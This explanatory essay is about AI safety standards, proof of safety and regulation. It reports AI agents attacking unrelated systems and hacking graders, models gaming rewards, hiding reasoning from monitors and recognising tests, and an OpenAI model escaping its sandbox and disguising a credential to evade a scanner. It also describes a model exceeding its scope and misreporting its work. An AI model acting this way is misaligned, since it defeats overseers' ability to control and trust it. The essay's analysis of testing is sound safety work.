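# Whether AI that cannot meet a safety standard should be allowed, and what makes an innovation good

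## The dispute and the terms it uses

Researchers in AI governance, the study of the rules under which people build and use artificial intelligence, disagree about what the law should do when developers cannot show that their systems are safe. Some hold that the law should forbid developers to build or release such systems. Opponents usually reply that such a ban would stop innovation. The strength of that objection depends on whether the innovations the ban would stop are worth having.

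An early, blunt demand for proof of safety came in October 2023, when scientists from China, Europe and North America met near Oxford for the first International Dialogue on AI Safety. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called on developers to "demonstrate the safety of their approach before training and deploying" AI systems, and Stuart Russell of UC Berkeley added that developers who cannot do that cannot build or deploy either, "Full stop." The statement the participants signed asks for less. It would have developers of the most advanced models satisfy regulators that a system will not cross certain *red lines*, meaning specific behaviours or uses that the rules forbid outright. A system could respect every red line and still cause a kind of damage nobody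 had thought to list.

On the other side, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, thinks that market forces are enough and that "we don't need any new laws" (Huamani, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026). President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in November 2026 that the United States opposes anything that would "control and stifle" AI (Hürriyet Daily News, *US opposes globalist regulation of AI*, 2026). Huang calls new rules unnecessary and Trump calls them harmful, and a person could believe one without the other. Many politicians see merit in both sides. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, told reporters that "you don't want to stifle innovation" but also that Congress should mitigate the more advanced threats (Deseret News, *Companies warn AI needs to be reined in*, 2026).

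By the autumn of 2026 some of the loudest calls for rules came from AI developers themselves. On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay in favour of slowing down, and Sam Altman, his counterpart at OpenAI, agreed within hours. On 29 September the leading laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for limits on 30 November, and that Amodei suggested giving the government authority to block training or releases. No new law had followed. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that startups, unlike large companies, cannot afford to follow. The Week's press round-up, *Could regulations reduce the risk from Artificial Intelligence?*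 (2026), reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a ban on artificial superintelligence, while many in the administration feared that a pause would help China. On 3 December Jensen Huang told a Senate committee that "America must win the global AI competition" (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026), though that hearing concerned chip exports rather than safety rules.

### Why developers cannot read off what a model will do

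Someone who writes a payroll program specifies each step, and another programmer can read the code and work out what it does with a given input. Large programs have bugs, but each bug is in a line that somebody wrote and somebody can find. An AI model's behaviour depends instead on a vast collection of numbers, called parameters or weights. A training procedure sets them through many small adjustments, each of which brings the model's output a little closer to what the developer is scoring for. The developer chooses the examples, the scoring and the length of training, but nobody chooses the numbers themselves, and nobody can yet fully predict from them what the model will do in a new situation.

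In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error and receives a reward for passing tests. Passing a test usually means doing the task the developer wants done, but sometimes a model can pass without doing it. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that more capable systems get better at gaming their rewards and will bypass safety guardrails if cheating gets a higher score.

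In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that a swarm of agents attacked targets that were unrelated to its task and that nobody had asked it to attack, and also tried to hack the grader that scored it. Amodei runs a competitor of OpenAI, so readers might discount his account a little, but he also says that similar, milder incidents happened at his own company.

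That leaves testing, which drug companies also rely on. A chemist cannot tell from a molecule everything it will do in a human body, so societies run trials. But a pill does not act differently because it is in a trial, as an AI model might. Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models have shown patterns of hiding their reasoning, or of writing a cover story for the people who monitor them. She spoke to more than two dozen people, but the researchers she quotes are anonymous, so outsiders cannot check the individual claims. If the claims are true, a clean test result could come from a safe model or from one that behaves well only when observed. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution says in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) that regulation will have less power without "scientifically valid" ways of testing models.

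In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the picture of AI as a roll of cosmic dice, though he grants that the risk will never be precisely zero. A standard that demanded zero risk would therefore forbid every model, so anyone who asks for proof of safety has to say how much proof, and of what.

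### Harm, standards and the two ways to be wrong

A *harm* is a setback to somebody's interests, such as their life, health, property or freedom. Drivers suffer harm when a bridge collapses under them. *Risk*, in the narrow sense economists often use, is a possible harm whose probability people can estimate. Airlines have flown so many flights that an insurer can estimate the chance of an engine failure. *Uncertainty* is a possible harm whose probability nobody can estimate. When a volunteer takes the first dose of a wholly new kind of drug, the doctors have animal data and a theory, but no data from people.

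People call both of these "risk" in everyday speech, and the difference is easy to miss when discussing AI. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a swarm like the one in the Hugging Face incident could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His forecast includes a time frame and an amount of damage but no probability, and it is hard to see what record anyone could use to estimate one.

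A *safety standard* is a stated condition that a system must satisfy before anyone may build, release or use it. The condition may concern behaviour, risk or evidence. For an airliner, a regulator could require that the aircraft keep flying after one engine fails, that catastrophic failures stay below a certain rate per flight hour, or that the manufacturer run specified tests and submit the results. A manufacturer can meet the last requirement even with bad results, unless the standard also specifies which results are acceptable.

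The same gap appears in proposals for AI. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, favours building smarter AI while limiting how capable it becomes relative to people. It would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each successive threshold of capability. How strict these limits would be depends on what counts as "sufficient". Downes (2026), in a short commentary with the same title, took the proposal to be a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems too harsh, since a threshold with a real test would be a limit. But OpenAI has only proposed when a standard would apply, and somebody still has to write the test.

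The law can enforce a safety standard before a product is released or after it causes harm. Under *prior approval*, a company may not release a product until an authority has accepted the evidence that it is safe. New medicines are commonly regulated this way. The company carries the *burden of proof*, so a drug cannot be sold if its trials are inconclusive. Under *liability after the fact*, nobody needs permission, but whoever causes harm must pay for it, as a contractor pays when a badly built bridge collapses. In Huamani's report, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta relies on liability to argue that companies already have enough reason to be careful. This argument is reasonable for harms that a company can afford to pay for, but it looks weaker for damage on the scale that Amodei has in mind. Senators have also discussed a duty of care, under which the commerce secretary could ask developers for proof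 of reasonable precautions, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

An authority that decides in advance whether to allow something can make two mistakes. It makes a *false approval* when it allows something harmful, such as a drug that later damages patients' hearts. It makes a *false refusal* when it forbids something safe, such as a harmless drug, and the people the drug would have helped stay ill. Better tests reduce both mistakes, but with the tests it has, a regulator that sets a stricter standard will block more harmless drugs as well as more harmful ones.

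Much of the dispute over AI is about which of these mistakes to fear. Bengio and Russell fear false approvals, while people who warn about lost innovation fear false refusals. The warning about lost innovation has some merit even if every safety worry is sincere, because a system may be safe even though its developer has not shown that it is. A rule that requires proof of safety excludes systems for missing evidence as well as for bad evidence, and some of those systems would have done no harm.

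### Allowed by whom, and to do what

People who argue about what a developer should be "allowed" to do may be talking about ethics, law or company policy. An act is *morally permissible* if it is not wrong, and *legally permitted* if no law forbids it. Company policy permits an act if it passes the company's own checks. Acts often meet one of these standards but not another. For example, a pilot who skips a legally required form before a flawless flight has broken the law but may have wronged nobody.

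*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well its actions match human values and intentions. The delay was voluntary, because the law allowed the company to proceed. Some insiders whom Mills interviewed think that companies should stop training new models entirely. This is a moral judgment against work that both the law and the companies' own policies allow.

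A weakness of company rules is that the company can change them. In a coalition letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others ask for binding standards set by the government instead of the companies. But even if a release would be wrong, it takes a further argument to show that the state should forbid it, because the state has to be able to tell which releases are wrong. In Huamani's report, Elon Musk says that an official without deep technical knowledge would find it quite difficult to judge whether a model should be released, and suggests giving competitors a week or two to examine it.

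What the developer is asking to do also matters. *Building* a system means training it. *Internal use* means running it inside the company, for instance to write code or help design the next model. *Release* means giving outsiders access, either through a paid service or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. With many products, such as drugs, the public worries mainly about release, since a compound locked in a laboratory doesn't hurt patients.

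AI models can do harm before they are released. The plainest evidence is the Hugging Face attack, which by Mills's account unreleased models carried out. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told her. Thieves can steal a model's weights as soon as the weights exist. A company that uses a model to help develop its successor also moves towards *recursive self-improvement*, in which models build better versions of themselves without human guidance. Anthropic has adopted an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a frontier-advancing model, one more capable than those before it, for such research. VandeHei and Allen report that Amodei wants Congress to consider a wait of 60 to 90 days.

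"No proof, no release" is the milder form of the demand. Russell's version also covers building, and the coalition letter also calls for examinations before internal deployment. Mills found that people at the companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models in-house permanently. That policy would comply with a ban on release, but the companies would still be running the models that frighten them most.

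### How the second question grows out of the first

"It would stop innovation" can express several complaints. When Sacks objects that compliance is a fixed cost that big laboratories can absorb and makers of small custom models cannot, he is worried about who gets to innovate. Critics in Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) similarly feared that certification could entrench the companies that already have lawyers and security teams. The complaint about China concerns where innovation happens, since a rival country could still build what the United States refuses to build. This worry can apply even when the technology is bad, because a government may want a weapon it wishes nobody had invented if an adversary is about to have it.

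The remaining complaint, that people will go without something valuable, rests on the usually unstated premise that the thing refused was worth having. Suppose a regulator wrongly refuses two safe drugs. One would have cured a disease that nothing else cures, and the other would have duplicated a pill that every pharmacy already stocks at the same price. The regulator has made the same mistake twice, but patients lose a great deal from the first refusal and almost nothing from the second. Even an accurate count of false refusals therefore can't show how much people lose under a strict rule unless someone also judges how valuable the refused drugs were.

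People involved in AI disagree widely about how much would be lost by holding it back for safety. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so he considers not building it a real loss. Altman concedes that safety work has "significant costs" and slows progress, but thinks it is well worth doing. Huang says innovation and safety can go together, in which case there may be little need to trade one for the other. Satya Nadella of Microsoft has written that AI is "not worth pursuing" unless it helps humanity and is under human control. If he is right, refusing a system that really is out of control loses nothing of value, whatever else the system can do.

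Nadella's condition does not settle the matter for a regulator, who has to decide before anyone knows whether the system is under control. The expected loss from refusing a system therefore depends on how likely it is to be safe and how much good it would do. Nick Reese, a former Homeland Security official, would change how people measure that good. He asked, in Huamani and Chan's report, why AI should not count as successful the way airlines do, by running on time and not crashing. People who already use "innovation" as a word of praise may have answered his question without looking at any particular system.

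## What it means to be unable to meet a safety standard

A developer may be unable to meet a safety standard because the system is dangerous, because it is harmless but poorly tested, or because no system could meet the standard. People on both sides of the dispute use the phrase "cannot meet" for all three, although a regulator would have quite different reasons for refusing permission in each case.

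### Five situations behind one phrase

Suppose a company wants to run driverless taxis in a city where the law requires them to have no more serious crashes per mile than human drivers. The company tests the cars with a person at the wheel ready to take over, and they crash seriously at twice the human rate. In this case *the system was tested and failed*. This is the easiest case for refusing permission, because the regulator has evidence of danger. But the evidence covers only one version of the car in one setting. The company can fix the software and apply again, or ask to run the cars at walking pace around a retirement village.

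Suppose instead that the cars have driven ten thousand miles without a crash. This doesn't show that they are safe, since human drivers also usually manage ten thousand miles without a serious crash, but it isn't evidence against them either. More driving would settle the matter, so a refusal at this point means "not yet", and it is a false refusal if the cars are in fact good.

More testing doesn't help when no existing method could show that the system is safe. Suppose the law required an AI developer to show that its model would never deceive the people overseeing it, even when it was sure of getting away with it. A tester would have to convince the model that nobody was watching and then check that it was convinced, which nobody can do reliably yet. Every application would therefore fail, even one from a careful developer with an honest model. A refusal on these grounds is a moratorium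 on a whole class of systems until somebody invents the method, and the regulator should defend it as one.

Sometimes a company knows how to comply, but compliance would be ruinously expensive. It matters whether the cost is too high for the company or too high for the safety it buys. A restaurant that can't afford a refrigerator shouldn't serve raw fish, and its poverty is no reason to relax the rules. Disproportionate cost is a better excuse, and British safety regulation allows for it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets whoever is responsible for a risk stop reducing it once further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. A company that has reached this point has complied, though it would have failed under a fixed limit on risk, however expensive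 the next improvement was.

Finally, some standards are impossible for any system to meet. If the city required that the taxis never hit anybody, a pedestrian could cause a violation by stepping out closer than the braking distance. Feakins and his co-authors, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, give the example of a nuclear plant, which always carries some risk of a radiological spill. They call the risk left over after all precautions *residual risk*, and someone has to decide whether to accept it. A standard that allows no residual risk is a ban. Bans are sometimes right, but a legislature that wants one should argue for it openly rather than make companies collect test results that could never change the decision.

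People can easily shift between these situations in an argument. An opponent of regulation might call a standard impossible when it is only expensive to meet, and a supporter might treat a missing proof of safety as a failed test.

### How failure looks under different standards

Some standards forbid a behaviour, some limit a risk with a number, and some require a procedure.

A red line, such as a rule that an AI agent must never copy itself to another computer without permission, is a standard of the first sort. One confirmed instance shows that a model violates the rule, but even a million tests without one can't prove that it complies. In practice a regulator will settle for less than proof. It will then have to say how many clean tests are enough or which tests the developer must run, so it ends up with a number or a procedure after all.

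Under a numerical limit, such as one serious failure per million tasks, a single failure does not necessarily disqualify a system. A developer can miss the limit because its system fails too often or because it has too little data to rule out a higher failure rate. A developer whose system has completed ten thousand tasks without a serious failure still has too little data.

A standard that requires a procedure might oblige a developer to run certain tests, hire outsiders to attack the system and keep records of both. A developer fails to meet it by missing a step, which an auditor can find without understanding the model. But a developer can complete every step and still have a dangerous system, a problem that Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety".

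Companies' own standards can be harder to classify. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised not to deploy models that reach a "High" capability threshold until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". At the "Critical" threshold, the same condition applies during development, even if the company plans no release. The condition sets no numerical limit and forbids no specific behaviour. An internal group recommends which safeguards are enough, and OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, so the leadership decides whether a model meets the standard. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company was rewriting its rules and had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run.

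### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and that the trials are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the others. The chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually look for the *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

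(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p*, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, is about 3/*n*. After 300 trials without a failure, the bound is 1 in 100. If the true rate were higher than that, at least 95% of series of 300 trials would include a failure. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but 300 trials aren't enough to show that.

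To support a claimed failure rate, a developer needs about three divided by that rate in trials without a failure. For a rate of one in a million, that is three million trials. If one failure occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the developer needs 4.7 million trials. Fixing the fault, strictly speaking, creates a new system, so the count of trials restarts at zero.

Aviation regulators limit catastrophic failures to about one per billion flight hours. Showing this by flying would take three billion hours without a catastrophe, or more than 340 years with a thousand aircraft in the air day and night. Aircraft makers calculate the failure rate instead. If each of two hydraulic systems fails about once in 100,000 hours, and nothing makes them fail together, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. This calculation depends on knowing what the parts are and how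 they fail. Nobody can yet divide an AI model into parts like that, so its developer has to rely much more on testing the whole model.

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles at the time. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car is at least as safe, its maker would need about 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million). A fleet of a hundred cars, driving around the clock at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take about twelve and a half years. A more demanding test, estimating the death rate to within 20%, would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles and about 400 years.

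The shortest test, which requires 275 million miles without a death, would also fail many good cars. Over that distance, a car exactly as safe as a human driver would cause three deaths on average and have only a 5% chance of causing none. A car twice as safe would cause one and a half on average and have about a 22% chance of causing none. A regulator using this test would therefore have more than a 75% chance of rejecting a car that could halve road deaths. To have an 80% chance of passing, a car would need to be about thirteen times as safe as a human driver. A longer test that allowed a few deaths would wrongly reject fewer cars, but it would need far more driving.

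AI developers have an advantage over carmakers because many of their trials are quick. A company can run three million short conversations with a chatbot in much less time than it takes to drive 275 million miles. If the formula applied unchanged to those conversations, the company could use them to demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in a million. But the formula relies on assumptions that tests of AI models don't satisfy.

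### Why a model's test results count for less

Calculating an upper bound on the failure rate from the number of trials assumes that the trials are independent. Imagine a test of 3,000 prompts, made by writing 100 scenarios and rewording each of them 30 times. If the model treats all the rewordings of a scenario alike, the developer has effectively run only 100 trials, and the upper bound is 3%, not the 0.1% calculated from 3,000. A related problem arises after release. All copies of a model share the same weights, so a trick that works on one copy will probably work on the others. Human drivers also make many mistakes, but published instructions don't cause a thousand of them to make the same mistake at once.

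The formula also assumes that the trials resemble the situations the system will meet in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for which this was not true. The model could work by itself for very long periods and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. After the usual tests, OpenAI let some of its staff use the model, and they saw kinds of misbehaviour that the tests had missed.

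In one case, the model was working on a public benchmark and was told to post the results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The benchmark's instructions said to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour looking for a hole in its sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it off the outside network, found one, and posted on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at that point. In another case, a scanner stopped the model from using a login credential, so the model split the credential in two, disguised the pieces, and put them back together when it needed them. It told the user what it was doing. Each step might have looked acceptable to a monitor that checked one action at a time.

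OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions better and added a monitor that follows the whole task. It then replayed a small set of the earlier episodes. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. One of the misses was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on that machine if it had not timed out. Several weeks after restoring access, OpenAI had observed no serious circumvention.

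That is encouraging, but it is hard to turn into a failure rate. The replayed episodes had already gone wrong, so they provide little evidence about new kinds of failure. OpenAI does not give the number of sessions in the weeks of clean use, so 3/*n* cannot be calculated. The company says that test conditions "will never perfectly match" those of actual use, and concludes that developers should combine testing with limited, monitored deployment. This seems right as engineering, but it is a problem for a rule that requires all the evidence before anyone uses the system, since some of the evidence comes only from use.

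Tests also provide weaker evidence of safety if the model can recognise them. Suppose a model misbehaves at rate *p* when it takes a situation to be real, always behaves well when it thinks it is being tested, and recognises a share *q* of the tests. Testers will then see failures at a rate of only *p*(1 − *q*), and the upper bound on *p* after *n* clean trials becomes 3/[*n*(1 − *q*)]. If the model recognises 90% of the tests, 3,000 clean trials give the same bound as 300 trials of a model that recognises none. If it recognises all of them, the trials provide no evidence about *p*. The testers don't know *q*, and asking the model may not reveal it.

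A failed test is much less likely to mislead than a passed one, because a model may have a reason to look better than it is while people are watching, but it rarely has a reason to look worse. A regulator therefore has better grounds for blocking a model that fails than for clearing one that passes.

The failure rates that researchers report for AI are far higher than aviation's. Feakins and colleagues cite work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Scheming means covertly pursuing aims that the developer did not intend. This is a large improvement, but 1% is ten thousand times one in a million. The comparison is a little unfair because researchers build such tests to provoke scheming. Ordinary use may provoke it far less, though nobody knows how much less.

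### Building a safety case

Test results alone can't show that a system is safe enough, so engineers in dangerous industries combine them with everything else they know in a *safety case*. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that governments encourage AI companies to write safety cases, and that governments consider using them to judge compliance with future regulation.

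*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual components of a safety case. A *claim* is a statement about the system that is either true or false. *Evidence* is something that establishes facts, such as test results. An *argument* is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

A bank might want to use an AI model to answer customers. Its main claim could be that the model will not move anyone's money without permission. The bank could divide this into two smaller claims: that the model can reach the payment system only through a confirmation screen, and that neither the model nor an outsider can get around the screen. As evidence for the second claim, it might offer a report from hired attackers who tried for six weeks and failed. It would argue that these attackers had more time and better access than a criminal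 would have. A critic could then challenge specific steps, for example by objecting that criminals may have better tools next year, or that the attackers may never have tried asking the model to help them.

If a safety case doesn't explain how its evidence supports its claim, readers have to guess why the evidence is supposed to be enough. Feakins and colleagues find this fault in a published template for AI safety cases, which goes straight from evidence to the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", with no argument in between.

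Their larger complaint is that most safety cases for frontier models justify releasing a model that already exists, on the grounds that the developer has tested it and found nothing wrong. An aircraft is safe because of decisions its designers made throughout development, and tests of whether its engines withstand bird strikes are one part of the argument for its safety. On this view, a safety case for an AI model should begin before training, with the choice of data and methods, and continue until the developer retires the model.

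Frontier developers also lack an agreed list of hazards. One influential framework focuses on catastrophes, which it defines by thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model with a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only once the damage passes that threshold, and who decides. Frontier developers have no equivalent of ISO 26262, the international standard that gives carmakers graded safety levels, and mostly set levels for themselves.

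Lee and colleagues, most of them at Australia's national science agency, think there is a more basic problem. Traditional safety cases rest on the assumption that engineers built the system to a specification and that the same input gives the same output. But AI developers discover what a model can do after they have trained it. For many tasks they have no agreed right answer to score it against, so they argue that the model is no worse than the people or software it replaces, even though nobody certified those either. When a company builds a product on another company's model, the supplier may also change the model after the safety case is written. Lee and colleagues propose templates for safety cases that developers keep updating as they learn more.

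The York researchers think that AI developers have neglected engineering methods they could be using, while Lee and colleagues stress that these methods suit a different kind of machine. Both can be right, because the developer of an unpredictable model can still record each known hazard and what was done about it, but that record won't include hazards nobody has seen.

A more basic objection, from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, is that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case *is* a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development, and that the criticism applies to safety cases done badly. That is a fair answer in principle, but a company that has spent a great deal on a model has an obvious motive to do its safety case badly.

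### What developers can show now

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for its own safety cases. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Full safety cases are for now an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

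卜 describes OpenAI's training safety rules in more detail in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. A safety case must cover how the company trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. Staff must also track whether the model notices that it is in a test and adjusts its behaviour. Another team member then writes a dissenting report on weaknesses in the argument, and the training team must respond. Any one of several senior reviewers can veto the run. If staff leave a priority alert unanswered for too long, training pauses automatically. When someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security hole, the company must start its procedure for pausing all affected runs.

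These rules apply during training, so they partly address the York researchers' complaint about timing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, similarly spreads precautions over the life of a model, with containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. The company still lacks a way to make its evidence as strong as an aircraft maker's. By its own account, it would struggle to comply if a law required such strong evidence now, as much because it lacks a method as because it lacks effort.

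A developer can, however, show that a model falls short. Also on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. The Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model had improved in some respects, such as laziness, but "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". It also fell short in how it reported its work to users. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that OpenAI's internal tests also found more deception than in the model's predecessor, including cases in which the new model did not accurately disclose what it had done. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports a similar explanation from Jain and adds that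 the model would go beyond its task without checking back for directions.

This system failed its tests, and OpenAI refused to release it, to its own disadvantage, just before its annual conference for software developers. The decision is decent evidence that alignment tests can catch some faults and that a company will sometimes act on the results. It is weaker evidence about the models that pass, because a model with the same faults that was better at hiding them might well have gone on sale in October.

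Jain's public remarks don't quantify the safety standard, so outsiders can't tell how far short the model fell. Jain also distinguished release from internal use, saying that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but that "when we ship it to users, we have an extremely high bar". This suggests that, under OpenAI's own rules, a model can be unfit for customers but acceptable for staff to use.

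## When no developer can comply

OpenAI admits that it cannot yet make its evidence as strong as an aircraft maker's. If the law demanded such evidence, developers could argue that nobody should have to provide it because nobody can. Stuart Russell answered this argument in July 2023, when he testified to a US Senate subcommittee. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, he wrote that companies should have to show that their AI systems meet specified safety criteria before selling them, and "If that's not possible, so be it."

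### Russell's argument, step by step

Russell has made the argument several times in slightly different words. Written out in full, it runs roughly as follows:

1. An advanced AI system may cause grave harm.
2. Whoever creates a danger of that kind owes the public a demonstration of safety before exposing anyone to it.
3. A developer owes this demonstration only if it builds the system.
4. A developer can choose not to build the system.
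5. Therefore a developer that cannot demonstrate safety can still do its duty, by not building, and has no excuse for going ahead.

Russell expects grave harm because models learn by imitating human writing. They may pick up human-like goals, and nobody can find out which ones. A capable system with a bad goal could gather resources, deceive people and resist interference. In February 2026 he compared the companies' race to Russian roulette (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*). He also told NDTV that nearly all the leading chief executives admit an enormous risk to humanity, and that one of them privately called a Chernobyl-scale disaster the best case, because it would make governments regulate. Outsiders can't check private remarks, but the argument requires only that AI *may* cause grave harm, which is hard to deny. The same is true of many other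 things, including new viruses in laboratories and large dams, so the argument depends mostly on the claim that developers must demonstrate safety.

Russell supports that claim with precedents. Sellers of medicines, aircraft and nuclear power have to show that their products are safe. So do sellers of sandwiches, which he says face far more regulations than AI does. American restaurants need about ten permits to open, yet some 50,000 new ones open every year. These examples show that requiring sellers to prove safety is normal. They are less helpful for a standard that nobody can meet, since any competent café can pass a hygiene inspection.

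His nuclear example comes closer. In September 2025 Russell helped present a call, signed by more than 200 prominent people, for governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026. Some companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at every kind of mental task. The Verge's *A ‘global call for AI red lines’ sounds the alarm* quotes him as saying that they can obey such limits "by not building AGI until they know how to make it safe". He said nuclear developers did not build plants until they had "some idea how to stop them from exploding".

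"Some idea" is a modest requirement. When Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor in Chicago in 1942, they had control rods and careful calculations, but no operating record and no regulator to satisfy. AI developers could reply that they also have some idea how to control their models, but Russell is asking them for much more.

He has also varied what developers must not do without first demonstrating safety. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), prepared for a Senate forum that December, he put the onus on developers before release. His "Full stop" at the Oxfordshire meeting two months earlier, which the Center for Human-Compatible AI reported, also covered building. A restriction on building is harder to defend because it depends on systems being able to endanger people before release, as the Hugging Face attack suggests some can.

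### Ought implies can

Developers might argue that they have no duty to demonstrate safety if no demonstration is possible. This plea of impossibility relies on a principle usually credited to Immanuel Kant, that *ought implies can*, which means that nobody has a duty to do what they can't. For example, a lifeguard who is locked in a room has no duty to swim out to a drowning child.

If the principle is true, it defeats a duty to do *X* when *X* is impossible, but not a duty to do *X* or abstain, because abstaining is still possible. Someone whose eyesight is too poor for a driving licence cannot pass the eye test by trying harder, but they can comply with the law by not driving. Similarly, if the rule is "demonstrate safety or don't build" and no developer can demonstrate safety, every developer can still comply by not building.

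The reply works only while a developer can still abstain. A company that has already published its model's weights can't take them back from people who downloaded them. In his December statement, Russell proposed that every copy of an open model should register itself and contain code that lets a regulator shut it down. Developers could perhaps do this for future models, but it wouldn't affect copies people already have, and he conceded in his July testimony that policing the spread of software seems "essentially impossible". For models already released, "ought implies can" is a good defence against a duty to withdraw them, although the company might still owe compensation for having released them.

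Abstaining can also be wrong even when it is possible. A doctor can withhold an unproven drug from a dying patient, but the patient may still have a complaint. Russell himself estimates that general-purpose AI could raise everyone on Earth to a respectable standard of living, a benefit he values at about 14 quadrillion dollars. Refusing to build it could therefore mean giving up a very large benefit, even if refusing is easy. At the 2025 briefing, Russell replied to this worry that people can have AI for economic development without an AGI that nobody can control, and that it is "nonsense" to think medical diagnosis requires "world-destroying AGI".

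He is surely right about diagnosis, which a much narrower system can do. But some benefits may not be separable from the danger in this way. The OpenAI model that disproved the unit distance conjecture also broke out of its sandbox, and its ability to work alone for long periods plausibly contributed to both.

### When a standard is really a ban

As long as no developer can meet a standard, it works as a ban, and its supporters should admit this. Some people argue for a ban openly. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a former British defence secretary calls for prohibiting superintelligence, which he now considers a threat comparable to nuclear war. A legislator who votes for "safety testing" may not realise that the vote would have the same effect as a ban.

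Unlike an outright ban, which lasts until a legislature repeals it, a standard that nobody can yet meet stops blocking developers as soon as one of them finds a way to comply. That gives companies a reason to look for one, and Russell expects his rules to push them into more research on making AI predictable and controllable. But there may be no way to comply. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, quotes Anthropic's view that the difficulty of building safe advanced AI could lie anywhere from "very easy to impossible". She recommends that a government project to build AGI keep the option of abandoning its goal if the evidence shows that nobody can reach it safely. If building safe advanced AI is impossible, Russell's standard is in effect a permanent ban, which he would presumably accept.

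Such a ban would be clumsy, however. Russell told the Senate that nobody knows how to write a criterion that prohibits only the systems that threaten human existence. He therefore suggested red lines for behaviour people can recognise now, such as an AI system copying itself, breaking into other computers, helping to make biological weapons or defaming real people. He calls these requirements "necessary but not sufficient" for safety.

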